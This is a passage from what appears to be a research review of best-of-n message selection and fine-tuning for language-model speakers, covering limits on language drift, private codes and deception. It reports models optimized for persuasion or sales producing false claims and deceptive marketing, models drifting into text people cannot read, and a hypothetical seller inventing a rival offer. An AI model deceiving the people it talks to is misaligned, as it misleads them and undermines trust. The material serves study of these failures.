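In a conversation, the system selects again at every turn. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of its turns, each given everything before it. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of this product with selection to the product without it. The partner's turns cancel because a partner who has seen the same conversation replies with the same probabilities in both cases. This leaves one log ratio for each of the speaker's turns, which averages at most log n − (n − 1)/n.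 Six turns with 20 candidates each therefore give a KL divergence of at most 6 × 2.05, or about 12.3 nats.

The limit on individual probabilities grows even faster. With 20 candidates at each of six turns, a given conversation could become up to 20^6, or 64 million, times as likely. Suppose a speaker restates its previous demand with probability 0.1 at each turn. Without selection, one conversation in a million would contain six restatements in a row. A scorer that always ranked restatements highest could raise the rate to 88% at each turn and 46% for all six. No single turn would look unusual, but a person would notice the pattern, much as people noticed it in Lewis and colleagues' bargaining systems.

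Rare faults are still less likely to get through. If each candidate is garbled with probability 0.001, the chance that the system sends any garbled message in six turns is at most 11%. This limit assumes that the probability stays at 0.001 in the conversations that selection leads to. A speaker that has just sent one strange message may be more likely to write another, and the reference distribution for the next turn already includes this effect.

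Beirami and colleagues prove a similar result for systems that select while a message is still being written. If the system chooses among n versions of each block of words, the limit on the KL divergence is the limit for a single selection multiplied by the average number of blocks. With n = 20, the limit for a caption written in four blocks is therefore about 8.2 nats, four times the limit for choosing among complete captions. Fried and colleagues used a slightly different procedure, guiding the message word by word, but it also had more freedom to change the language because it acted repeatedly during writing.

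### The reference distribution may not be good English

All these limits restrict how far the selected messages can move from what the speaker would have written alone. They do little to prevent drift from English unless the speaker alone writes good English under the same conditions.

Changing the sampling temperature can change those conditions. At each word, the speaker raises its probabilities to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales them to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely words more likely. Suppose that at every point in a ten-word message, one suitable word has a probability of 99.99%, and 1,000 unsuitable words share the remaining 0.01%. At a temperature of 1, about 0.1% of messages contain an unsuitable word, so selection among 20 candidates can send such a message at most 2% of the time. At a temperature of 1.5, 19% of messages contain an unsuitable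 word, and the limit rises to 98.6%. The formula and the weights are the same in both cases. The numbers are artificial, but raising the temperature to get more varied candidates carries this risk.

An unusual prompt can have an even larger effect. Zhu and colleagues' prompts made models write compressed text that people cannot read. With a prompt like that, the selected messages can stay very close to the reference distribution and contain no normal English. The same problem arises when the speaker has learned undesirable patterns in earlier training, as Dessì and colleagues' original captioner had.

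If people check the frozen speaker's messages first, the limit also bounds how often selection can produce garbled English. If they read 3,000 messages, written with the real prompt and temperature, and find no garbled ones, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.1%. Selection among 20 candidates would then send garbled messages at most 2% of the time. This bound still holds if the rate varies between situations, because the average of 1 − (1 − p)^n over different values of p never exceeds its value at the average p. But the situations checked have to be representative, and the check covers only faults that readers can recognize.

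### Comparison with a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty limits the language in a different way, by aiming to maximize

average reward − β × KL

The original speaker has a KL divergence of zero from itself, so its score is simply its average reward. The best possible speaker must score at least as well as the original, which means that β × KL cannot be larger than its gain in reward:

KL ≤ (gain in average reward) / β

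In the reference game, where rewards are +1 or −1, raising success from 75% to 85% raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.7. With β = 0.1, the weight Lazaridou and colleagues used, the KL divergence of the exact optimum is at most 2 nats, almost the same as the limit for choosing among 20 candidates.

The two methods can still treat a rare message very differently. The exact optimum multiplies each message's original probability by exp(reward / β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a garbled message has probability 0.001 and always leads the trained listener to the right picture, while every other message leaves the listener guessing. The average reward is 1 for the garbled message and 0 for the others. With β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the garbled message's weight by about 22,000 and sends it 96% of the time. Selection among 20 candidates would send it at most 2% of the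 time.

A heavier penalty reverses the comparison. With β = 1, the optimum sends the garbled message only 0.27% of the time, and the two methods match when β is about 0.33. Which method is stricter therefore depends on n and β, so a fair comparison has to report both.

A penalty also has an advantage when there is little to gain. If every message works equally well, the penalized optimum is the original speaker. Choosing the top-scoring message depends only on how the candidates rank, so a score difference of 0.001 can move the language as much as a difference of 1. Arbitrary scores could move it by the full 2.05 nats without improving success.

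In some special cases, choosing the top-scoring of n candidates produces exactly the same distribution as an ideal penalized speaker. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, for a single output and scores without ties, the two match when the speaker's reward is a constant plus β × (n − 1) × log F, where β is the weight of the penalty and F is the message's percentile. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the two methods also become similar for very long outputs if n grows exponentially with the KL divergence allowed.

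These results describe the ideal penalized speaker, which training may not reach because REINFORCE works from a limited number of noisy samples. The inequality still holds for an imperfect speaker if its penalized score is at least as high as the original's, but researchers have to measure whether it is. They can also track the KL divergence and stop training when it gets too high. Both checks usually average over the situations tested, so the speaker could still change a great deal in a few of them. The limit on selection applies to each situation separately, including untested ones, as long as the system chooses from n samples of the frozen speaker.

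## Drift that selection lets through

The limits on selection restrict how often the system sends each message, but not what the listener takes it to mean. If the scorer and the listener both learn from reward, they can settle on a private meaning for a sentence that is grammatical, true and common in the frozen speaker's output. This is pragmatic drift, and freezing the speaker doesn't prevent it.

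### A code made of ordinary sentences

Suppose both pictures show the boy with his kite in the same field, but one is slightly darker. Every caption the speaker writes fits both. The reranker and a joint listener could still win with a code in which any caption containing "boy" means the darker picture and any other caption means the lighter one. If half of the speaker's captions contain "boy", the chance that at least one of n candidates signals the correct picture is 1 − (1/2)^n. The reranker and listener would therefore win 75% of the time with two candidates, 97% with five and almost 100% with 20. A person reading the same captions would win half the time.

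A choice among n candidates can carry up to log₂ n bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. For 20 candidates that is 4.3 bits, and telling two pictures apart takes only one. The true limit is somewhat lower because the listener never sees the rejected candidates. For captions that fit both pictures equally well, the KL divergence limit of 2.05 nats also limits the information to about 2.95 bits, which is still nearly three times what the game requires.

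### Reranking captions that people wrote

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether private meanings can develop when the language can't degrade. They removed the captioner and had the product-of-experts reranker choose among captions people had written for the target picture, up to five per picture. The reranker trained with a joint listener, in three versions. In the first, both players' image-recognition networks stayed fixed. In the second, reward also changed the speaker's image network, and in the third it changed both. Because the speaker wrote no captions, only the reranker used the speaker's image network.

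| What reward changed | Joint listener | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 88% | 92% | −4 |
| Reranker and speaker's image network | 92% | 90% | +2 |
| Reranker and both image networks | 96% | 88% | +8 |

As more parts learned from reward, the trained pair did better and people did worse. In one game the system sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the trained listener picked the target. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat, or something no person would think of, such as how dark the picture is.

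The loss for people is small and could be chance. The paper doesn't state how many human judgements are behind these three figures. If there were 400 per version, as in the main comparison, the four-point drop from 92% to 88% has a margin of error of about four points, and each two-point step is well within that margin. The paper also gives only one result per version, so it doesn't show how much the figures would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

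The change in the gap between the two kinds of listener is more certain than the human decline. The gap moved by 12 points, more than twice what chance would plausibly produce with 400 judgements. But some of that movement may be harmless. A listener whose image network adapts to clip art may recognize hats and tents better, which would raise its success without any private code. The human decline and the hat example are therefore more direct evidence of private meanings.

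Selection helped even in the worst version, where people found the target 88% of the time, compared with 81% when the system sent one of the human captions at random. Like the first version, the standard rerankers keep both image networks fixed, partly to prevent this kind of drift. Keeping them fixed isn't always enough, since the product of experts still had an 11-point gap on machine-written captions.

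### Listeners that are sure about nonsense

A fixed listener can't learn a new code, but it makes errors, and a scorer that learns from the listener's choices can learn to exploit those errors. In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues trained a speaker against one fixed listener, and another listener could hardly use the speaker's messages. For a picture normally described as "red shape", one of the messages was "suppressed suppressed Mix".

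To check that overconfidence was the cause, the researchers measured how uncertain listeners were about three groups of messages:

- normal descriptions of the shapes
- messages in which about half of the word pieces came from normal descriptions
- messages with no normal word pieces at all

A sensible listener would be sure about the first group and would guess for the last. The single listener was confident about all three.

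Wang and colleagues then compared two ways of averaging several predictions. The first, an ensemble, averages the predictions of the separately trained listeners, each at least 92% accurate on normal descriptions. The second, dropout, takes less computation. It runs one listener many times and switches off a random tenth of its internal signals each time.

Averaging over listeners can help, as a small example shows. The speaker's loss is −log of the probability the listener gives to the target. If one listener gives the target 99% after reading a nonsense string, the loss is 0.01, and training can hardly lower it by changing the string. If 30 listeners are equally confident but split evenly among the three pictures, the average probability for the target is about one third and the loss is 1.10, the same as for a random guess.

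As the ensemble grew from 1 listener to 10, 20 and 30, the speaker's success with new listeners caught up with its success with the training listeners. Dropout brought no such improvement, presumably because 30 runs of one network mostly share its mistakes, and messages produced with it still included strings such as "Pagan imprison Mix". Even 30 listeners only partly repaired the language. The 48% share of normal word pieces had a standard error of 12 points over ten training runs, and for "gray shape" the speaker wrote "gray gray gray".

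Only part of this result applies to a frozen speaker. Wang and colleagues trained their speakers on the listener's judgements, whereas a frozen captioner would almost never propose "suppressed suppressed Mix", so a listener's confidence in it would do little harm. But the listener can still be overconfident, because it learned from human sentences and must now judge a model's sentences, which have their own mistakes and habits. Wang and colleagues also tested their speakers only on other neural listeners, so their results don't measure how much an ensemble helps people.

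### Ensembles with frozen speakers and real people

Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé (2023) provide that test in *Define, Evaluate, and Improve Task-Oriented Cognitive Capabilities for Instruction Generation Models*. Their speakers write directions for walking through a building, which people then follow in a simulator made from photographs. The three speakers are neural networks trained on human directions and then frozen. For each route, a speaker produced its usual output and ten samples, and a scorer chose one of these 11 sets of directions.

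The scorer's listener models are programs that follow directions through the same simulated buildings. With an ensemble, ten programs each follow every candidate, and a candidate's score is the average similarity between their routes and the intended one. The table shows how closely people's routes matched the intended route, on a scale up to 100. Directions written by people score 71.0.

| Scorer | GPT-2 speaker | LSTM speaker | Transformer speaker |
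|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 45.3 | 49.4 |
| One listener (VLN-BERT) | 38.9 | 39.8 | 46.2 |
| Ten listeners (EnvDrop-CLIP) | 37.8 | 53.1 | 57.3 |
| Ten listeners (VLN⟳BERT) | 43.4 | 56.4 | 54.2 |
| People | 72.9 | 76.2 | 75.2 |

Selection with one listener made two of the three speakers worse than no selection. Both ensembles improved those two speakers, though one ensemble barely improved GPT-2. The single listener in the table is a different program from those in the ensembles, so the number of listeners isn't the only difference. Zhao and colleagues separately compared ten listeners with one, using the same type of program throughout, and found that ten did better for two speakers.

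Some of the evidence is weak. Each figure comes from 75 routes, with one person following each set of directions. Of the gains from model listeners, only the LSTM speaker's 11-point gain was statistically significant at the 5% level. For the Transformer speaker, the second ensemble brought people's routes closer to the intended ones, but the share who reached the destination fell from 54.7% to 52.0%.

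Zhao and colleagues also examined why model listeners are unreliable scorers. When the directions were written by people, two of the three types of listener scored about 65 for how closely their routes matched those of human followers. On the speakers' directions, the score fell to between 40 and 52. A listener can therefore do well on the usual test of following human directions and still score a frozen speaker's messages unreliably. Testing the listener on the speaker's own messages, with people as the reference, would reveal the problem before anyone relied on its scores.

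### What a fixed listener can't rule out

Keeping the listener fixed stops it from developing new conventions with the scorer, but the speaker and listener may already share some. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) paired a ready-made captioner and image-retrieval system without training either. The retrieval system had to find the captioned picture among ten frames from the same video scene. It succeeded 27.9% of the time with the captioner's sentences and 17.4% with sentences people wrote to tell the frames apart.

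The researchers then gave people 1,044 of these puzzles, chosen so that the retrieval system was right on half of them with the machine captions. People using the same captions were right 12.8% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. With human captions, they were right 54.3% of the time. The machine captions looked like plain English but were often vague or wrong, such as "A picture of a kitchen with a bunch of televisions on it."

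Both systems used CLIP to process pictures, which may be why they shared cues that people can't use. Dessì and colleagues tested only this pair and don't know what the cues were. Still, a reranker that used this retrieval system as its fixed listener would choose messages by a standard that has little to do with what people can use. A safer scorer would use a different image network from the speaker's.

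### More listeners, more caution and more people

Using several listeners has a similar weakness if they all learned from the same material. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's responses for training and reranking. Ensembles did better than single models, especially when their members had separate pretraining, not just separate fine-tuning. But some faults got through every ensemble because all the members made similar errors. Ten listeners trained on the same captions may likewise agree on the wrong reading of an awkward phrase.

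Another approach lowers the score of unfamiliar messages directly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce part of a reward model's internal activity on typical responses. The small network makes larger errors on responses unlike those it learned from, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

adjusted score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error

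Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. With 512 candidates per problem on a set of school mathematics questions, the reward model's choices were correct 71.5% of the time, and the adjusted score raised this to 81.1%. The penalty alone reached 80.3%, so most of the improvement came from preferring typical answers.

This penalty would help against language drift that garbles messages, but not against "Mike has a hat", which is a typical caption. An ensemble of listeners could catch that case, because a listener that hadn't learned the private code would give each picture about 50% and so lower the caption's score. This works only if the extra listeners don't train with the reranker, since otherwise they could learn the code too.

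People are the most reliable listeners when the messages are meant for people. In Zhao and colleagues' study, having people rank the 11 candidates raised the score to between 72.9 and 76.2, slightly above the score for directions written by people. The frozen speakers had produced good directions, but the model listeners had failed to pick them out. Zhao and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a practical system can't have people judge every candidate before it sends one.

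People can also provide the reward for training a scorer, as Lazaridou and colleagues propose for later work. Once trained, the scorer takes much less work per message, but training it can require a great many judgements. People form private agreements too. Lazaridou and colleagues call the one behind "Mike has a hat" a conceptual pact, a term from research on human conversation. A scorer that learned from a few regular partners might pick up habits that strangers wouldn't understand, so the feedback should come from many people.

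### False messages that work

Private codes and listener errors produce messages that fail with people, so a test with people can expose them. A false message may succeed with people, in which case measuring task success won't reveal the problem. Suppose the speaker selling the $100 bicycle writes "Someone else has offered me $95" in 5% of its candidates, though nobody has made that offer. If the scorer ranks this claim highest, the speaker could send it in up to 46% of turns when selecting among 12 candidates. The sentence is good English, and the buyer understands it as any English speaker would.

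This problem is milder in the reference game. The product of experts sometimes used "tree" for the ground, and in one game it sent "the tent is in the tree". It gave no weight to the captioner's probability when it chose among the candidates, so a true description scored higher only if it was more useful. When CHAI was selling things, its frozen model similarly invented facts about them.

The largest test of selecting messages for their effect on real people comes from political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tens of thousands of British adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to change their minds. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a scorer that predicts how far a reply will move a person's opinion. At each turn, a language model proposed at least 12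 replies and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

With two open Llama models as speakers, selection, which left the weights unchanged, raised the average change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points but lowered the share of accurate factual claims by 2.22 points. The study also tested training the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This raised accuracy by 4.89 points but had no clear effect on persuasion.

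Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, and selection added about 1.15 claims per conversation. Selecting replies with more factual claims will also let through more false ones. The scorer doesn't seem to have selected claims because they were false. After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate ones persuaded better. Telling the larger Llama model to make up information increased its inaccurate claims by 2.51 points without making it more persuasive. The researchers take this as some evidence that the loss of accuracy was a side effect.

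Selection had less effect on the commercial models, adding 0.63 points of persuasion on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' replies may vary less, which leaves the scorer less to choose from. If so, the scorer would also have fewer false claims to promote.

Instructing a model to be truthful may not be enough to prevent deception. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimized language models to win over simulated customers and found a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Models produced deceptive marketing even when explicitly told to stay truthful.

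Human feedback doesn't solve this problem either. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their scorer on real changes in people's opinions, but a person who believes a false claim gives the same feedback as one who believes a true claim. Truth therefore has to be scored separately. In a reference game, a program can compare each description with a list of what is in the picture. For political claims, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search, whose accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. They applied it after the conversations had ended, but a similar checker could screen the candidates before the system sends one.

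## What selection costs in task success

A truth checker can reject a false candidate, but like any scorer, it can't replace it with a true one that works. If none of the frozen speaker's candidates would accomplish the task, the only remedies are to draw more candidates or to change how the speaker writes them.

### Whether a good candidate turns up

Suppose a fraction p of the speaker's messages would work in a given situation. The chance that at least one of n independent candidates works is

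1 − (1 − p)^n

If each candidate independently has a probability p = 0.02 of working, the chance that at least one works is 33% with 20 candidates and 87% with 100. Reaching 95% takes 149 candidates. In a two-picture game, the listener can still guess correctly half the time when no candidate works, so even a perfect scorer would bring success to about 67% with 20 candidates and 93% with 100.

The same formula limits how often selection can pick a garbled message. If n candidates are likely to include a rare good message, they are just as likely to include an equally rare bad one. The table gives the number of candidates needed for a 95% chance of a useful message, and the resulting limits on drift. The last column assumes that 0.1% of the speaker's own messages are garbled.

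| Useful messages from the speaker alone | Candidates needed | Limit on KL divergence, in nats | Limit on garbled messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 | 2.9% |
| 2% | 149 | 4.0 | 14% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 5.4 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7.0 | 95% |

A good scorer would stay far below the limits in the last column. But when the speaker rarely writes anything useful, the system has to rely on the scorer, because having few candidates no longer provides much protection.

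An average p can also be misleading. If the speaker writes useful messages 4% of the time in half of all situations and never in the other half, the average is still 2%. But with 100 candidates, the chance of a useful one is 49% overall, not 87%, and adding more candidates cannot raise it above 50%.

### What a thousand samples achieved

Andreas and Klein measured how human success changed with the number of captions their system sampled. They took these measurements on the scenes they used for tuning.

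| Captions drawn | People's success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 100 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 85% |

The first two tenfold increases added nine and eight points, and the third added two. With 200 pairs of scenes, a two-point difference could be due to chance.

Success rose much more slowly than the simplest coverage calculation predicts. If every caption either identified the target or left people to guess, a success rate of 66% would mean that 32% of captions identified the target. Ten draws would then include at least one such caption 98% of the time, and people would have succeeded in about 99% of games.

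One likely reason for the shortfall is that the working captions came mostly from easy pairs. When the two scenes differed by four objects, selection among 100 captions raised success from 78% to 94%. When they differed by a single object, success rose only from 50% to 64%, presumably because few captions mentioned that object. The model listener may also have failed to select captions that would have worked. More candidates would address the first problem and a better scorer the second, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. In Zhao and colleagues' study of walking directions, the scorer was clearly the problem.

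Andreas and Klein also tried giving a captioner only the objects that appeared in the target and not in the distractor. Its captions succeeded 78% of the time on the full set and 69% on the hard pairs, compared with 83% and 73% for selection. Telling the captioner which objects set the target apart therefore gave much of the benefit of selection. This method needs an exact list of the objects in each scene, which ordinary photographs don't come with.

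### A speaker that knows little about the task

Lazaridou and colleagues expected selection to work poorly with more general language models. To take an extreme case, a language model that has no information about the picture might write a sentence about a boy and a kite once in a million attempts. Selection would then need about three million candidates for a 95% chance of including one.

A prompt can supply the missing information, but this worked poorly with older models. In *Know your audience*, Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022) asked a speaker to describe a picture so that one listener would pick it out of four and a second listener would not. In one version, the second listener saw only grayscale copies, so the best strategy was to name colors. The score is the first listener's accuracy minus the second's, in percentage points.

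| Speaker | Clothing pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 8.9 | 0.3 |
| "the color of this image is" | 17.4 | −1.0 |
| "color:" | 11.8 | 1.3 |
| "colors in image:" | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Trained on reward | 42.2 | 15.6 |

Small changes in prompt wording made a large difference. With the last two prompts, the speaker tended to list many colors, and only the first was right. Reward training did far better, but on photographs the trained speaker wrote little except colors, such as "red and white", and both listeners found the target less often than before training.

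In this system, the language model's weights stayed fixed, but the adapter that converts the picture into input for the model was trained with reward. The speaker as a whole was therefore not frozen, and the limits based on n don't apply to it.

These results are weak evidence about current models, which follow written instructions far better. A prompt can now describe the target, the alternatives, the listener and the purpose of the message. For short descriptions, this has probably removed most of the problem that worried Lazaridou and colleagues. The tests by Tsvilodub and colleagues support this, since the language models were weaker at judging descriptions than at proposing them.

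Prompting seems a weaker remedy when success depends on an unusual strategy. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue that a prompted general model may leave many possible strategies unexplored. A selection policy can then learn to choose well among the candidates it receives and still lose to an opponent whose strategy they don't cover. Drawing more candidates may not help, since the earlier Werewolf system was already starting to repeat itself by the fourth candidate.

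Changing the prompt to improve coverage also means checking the speaker's language again.

### The computing cost of each message

A system that chooses among n candidates has to write and score n messages for every one it sends. An ensemble adds to the scoring because each of its members scores every candidate. With ten model listeners and 11 candidates, as in the walking-directions study, one set of directions requires 110 simulated walks.

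The delay need not grow as fast as the total computation, because independent candidates can run in parallel. Candidates that depend on earlier ones, as in the first Werewolf system, must run one after another.

Drawing candidates one at a time can also save work if the scorer can identify a good enough message. With p = 0.02 and a maximum of 149 candidates, a system that stops at the first such message draws about 48 on average. The limit for 149 candidates still holds, since the system never chooses from more than that. But drawing one at a time is slower when the hardware can produce all the candidates at once.

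Training takes a lot of compute at the start and adds little to each message afterwards, whereas selection takes extra compute for every message. In the bargaining experiments of Lewis and colleagues, rollouts had simulated more endings after 82 turns than reinforcement learning used conversations in total. The comparison is rough, because an ending is shorter than a full conversation and a training update takes more compute than generating text. Still, selection makes more sense for a few important messages than for millions of routine ones.

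Longer messages make the problem worse. Suppose a description has to include three details, and the speaker includes each one independently with probability 0.2. For a 95% chance that at least one candidate includes the first detail, the speaker has to generate 14 candidates. It has to generate 74 for a candidate with the first two details, and 373 for one with all three.

### Guiding the message as the speaker writes it

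A system can avoid this growth by choosing among continuations before the message is complete. In the three-detail example, it could draw 19 versions of each part and keep the best before moving on. This also gives a 95% chance of including all three details, but requires generating only about 19 messages' worth of text instead of 373.

Choosing a message part by part saves work but weakens the protection against drift. Choosing once among 373 complete messages makes any given message at most 373 times as likely and keeps the KL divergence at or below 4.9 nats. Choosing three parts in turn, each from 19 candidates, can make a message up to 19³, or 6,859, times as likely, and raises the limit on the KL divergence to 6.0 nats.

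The scorer also has to judge unfinished messages, which is harder than judging complete ones. *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts, 2018) applies the Rational Speech Acts formula to each word in turn. It scores the beginning of a message by how many of its possible endings would be true of each object.

Their example has a red dress, a blue dress and a red hat, and the speaker can say "dress", "red dress" or "red object". With no penalty for length, a speaker who compares complete messages describes the red dress as "red dress" half the time and uses each of the others a quarter of the time. A word-by-word speaker is more likely to start with "red" (57%) than with "dress" (43%). But after "red" it has to choose between "dress" and "object", so it says "red dress" only 38% of the time. Its most common message is just "dress", which could mean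 either dress.

Always taking the most informative next word gives "red dress" here, but Cohn-Gordon and colleagues prove only that, in general, this method produces a true message that lets a literal listener do at least as well as chance. They also point out that going word by word reduces computing only when a model can score partial messages directly, without a calculation over all possible complete messages.

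*Pragmatically Informative Image Captioning with Character-Level Inference* (2018) applies the method to a captioning network, one character at a time. This made the captions better at identifying their targets. Working with characters gave better results than working with words and took much less computation, probably in part because each step compares only a few dozen characters instead of thousands of words.

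This kind of guidance doesn't draw n samples, so n doesn't limit the drift. Instead, the captioner's probabilities limit it, and their effect weakens as the listener's score gets more weight.

### Steering a speaker with frozen weights

Takmaz, Brandizzi and colleagues (2023), in *Speaking the Language of Your Listener*, change the message by changing the speaker's internal state. They describe writing and ranking many candidates as inefficient. Their listener must find one of six photographs but was trained on only one of five subject areas, such as food or vehicles. A separate network, the simulator, is trained to predict which photograph this listener will pick.

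For each message, the system does the following:

1. The speaker converts the photographs into a list of numbers, its initial state, and writes a message from it.
2. The simulator predicts the listener's choice.
3. If the prediction is the target, the system sends the message.
4. Otherwise, the system adjusts the initial state in the direction that makes the right choice more likely, and the speaker writes a new message.
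5. This continues until the simulator predicts success or the system reaches a maximum number of attempts.

The table shows how often the model listener found the target. Guessing would succeed 16.7% of the time.

| System | Subject the listener knows | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 52.3% | 19.1% |
| Simulator of a listener that knows every subject | 65.1% | 19.1% |
| Simulator of this listener | 71.8% | 26.7% |

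The improvement on familiar subjects was large. On unfamiliar subjects, only an accurate idea of the listener's knowledge helped, and success was still low.

Takmaz and colleagues found that the messages often became unnatural. For a picture of a green salad, with a listener trained only on indoor scenes, the speaker produced "must bookshelves in the salad?" They note that people might not understand such messages, though the model listener might. The unnatural wording was partly due to the speaker, a small network that didn't always write fluently to begin with.

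Frozen weights gave little protection here because the adjusted state may be one that no set of photographs would produce. Takmaz and colleagues tested what another network could infer from the state. Before any adjustment, the network could identify the subject of the photographs perfectly but could not tell which listener the message was for. After three adjustments, it could identify the listener almost perfectly, but the state had begun to lose information about the photographs. The number of attempts doesn't limit this drift the way the number of candidates does, because each attempt comes from a different distribution.

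### Training a speaker on selected messages

Another way to save computation is to run selection in advance and train a new speaker to imitate the results. Andreas and Klein trained what they called a compiled speaker on captions that the full system had selected. It received both scenes and wrote one caption without any scoring. People succeeded 69% of the time with its captions, compared with 66% for the plain captioner and 83% for selection. The three-point gain over the plain captioner was not statistically significant. On the hardest pairs, which differed by one object, the compiled speaker scored 44% and the plain captioner 50%.

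Andreas and Klein suggest that the network may have been too simple to learn what selection does, or that the training pairs, which they chose at random, may have been too easy for it to learn much from. Many captions distinguish two very different scenes, so the selected ones contain little information about how to tell similar scenes apart. A larger network and harder pairs might therefore do much better.

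Training the speaker on selected messages changes its weights, so the original limit is no longer guaranteed to hold. A speaker that imitated the selected messages perfectly would stay within the limit for one round of selection, but further rounds multiply the effect. Choosing the best of 20 messages from a speaker that already writes like the best of 20 is the same as choosing the best of 400 from the original, and a third round makes it the best of 8,000. If the scorer always ranked garbled messages highest, they could rise from 0.1% of the original speaker's messages to 2% after one round, 33% after two and over 99.9% after three. Imitation errors could cause further changes that selection alone would not allow.

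The 2025 Werewolf method alternates between selection and training in order to find strategies that the original model doesn't propose. Each round has four stages:

1. A language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plays against itself and proposes several different statements at each turn.
2. A program groups statements with similar meanings, so that each group represents a strategy, such as pretending to be the Seer.
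3. The system works out how often to use each strategy with counterfactual regret minimization, a method from computer poker that repeatedly shifts play toward moves that would have done better.
4. The language model learns to prefer statements from the better strategies, and the next round starts with the new model.

The range of strategies grew. In the first round, one group of Werewolf statements gave away that the speaker was a Werewolf. This group later disappeared, and new groups emerged in which Werewolves invented investigation results or defended their partner. Seers learned to ask all the Villagers to vote for the same suspect.

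Xu and colleagues tested each version in 100 games per side against the final version. The table includes the earlier selection system.

| System | Wins as Werewolves | Wins as Villagers |
|---|---|---|
| After one round | 54% | 18% |
| After two rounds | 63% | 23% |
| After three rounds | 73% | 27% |
| Selection with a fixed language model | 69% | 25% |

The new method needed three rounds to overtake selection, and its final leads of four and two points are well within the reported spread of about 11 points. In a separate test of one round, training the language model raised the win rate from 63% to 70% as Werewolves and from 25% to 30% as Villagers, but these ranges overlap too. The steady improvement from round to round is encouraging, but the advantage over a frozen speaker remains unproven. The main results also cover only wins and correct role guesses, not how far the language moved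 from ordinary English.

### The best case for fine-tuning

A fair estimate of how much freezing a model reduces task success has to compare the frozen model with one that was fine-tuned well. In *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization* (2022), Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues repeated the French–English–German translation game and found much less drift than Lee and colleagues had. Plain reward training lowered the English score by 2.6 points, compared with 14.8 in the earlier study, and raised the German score by 12.3 points, compared with 8.2. The scores aren't directly comparable because the studies calculated BLEU differently. Noukhovitch and colleagues think the gap arose mainly because earlier experiments continued long after the German score had leveled off, which added drift without improving the translations.

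They also tested a penalty that keeps the speaker close to a running average of its own recent weights. A year later, Noukhovitch and colleagues' Elastic Reset instead replaced the speaker with the running average at regular intervals, each time restarting the average from the original model. This repeatedly pulls the speaker back toward its original language while keeping some of what it has learned.

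The table shows final scores from both studies. The second used a newer type of network, so only comparisons within a study are meaningful.

| Training of the French–English translator | German, 2022 | English, 2022 | German, 2023 | English, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 25.1 | 32.6 | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Reward only | 30.3 | 30.0 | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| Reward and a penalty for improbable English | 30.2 | 31.5 | 33.2 | 30.8 |
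| Reward and practice on human translations | 28.5 | 32.9 | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Reward and a penalty for leaving the running average | 29.8 | 32.6 | – | – |
| Elastic Reset | – | – | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Compared with training on reward alone, freezing the speaker lowered the German score by 5.2 points in the first study and 2.4 in the second. The running-average penalty recovered 4.7 of the 5.2 points, and Elastic Reset recovered 2.1 of the 2.4, both without lowering the final English score. This is strong evidence that reward can improve a speaker's weights without visibly damaging its language.

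This result is weaker evidence against selection, because the frozen translator wrote only one translation and had no scorer. Selecting among several translations might have closed part of the gap. The 2022 study also judged methods by the sum of the English and German scores, and set the learning rates so that this sum would peak near the end of training. Computing the sum requires correct English translations, and a speaker learning a new task may have no such reference for deciding when to stop. The average score could also stay the same while scores on a few kinds of sentence changed.

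When the listener is a program, training it can recover some of the lost success without changing the speaker's language. In the first study, the frozen system's German score rose from 18.0 to 25.1 because the second translator, which acts as the listener, continued to learn. In the 2022 tests, the trained listeners generally still understood ordinary English.

A more recent paper, *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025), trains the speaker and keeps the listener fixed. The speaker, a small pretrained model called T5, summarizes a passage for the listener, a question-answering model that can't read the original. The speaker's reward depends on how closely the listener's answer matches the correct one.

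The reward rose during training, so the speaker learned to pass on more useful information, partly by writing more. Summaries grew from about 50% of the passage's length to over 70%, and their wording moved closer to the original. When Stöpler and colleagues penalized length strongly, the summaries lost many of their small grammatical words and read like telegrams. The listener could still use such text, since removing common words from the passages had lowered its performance only slightly in an earlier test. A penalty based on how improbable the text was under the listener model caused much less of this damage.

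None of the versions improved the speaker's grammar. A speaker that started with little language training did much worse, and its output soon turned into nonsense without any gain in reward. So even with a competent fixed listener, fine-tuning depended on a speaker that already wrote well and a penalty that suited the task. Selecting summaries by the listener's answers would probably also favor long ones, but only within the range of lengths the pretrained speaker already produces.

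## The same procedure in language-model alignment: best-of-n sampling

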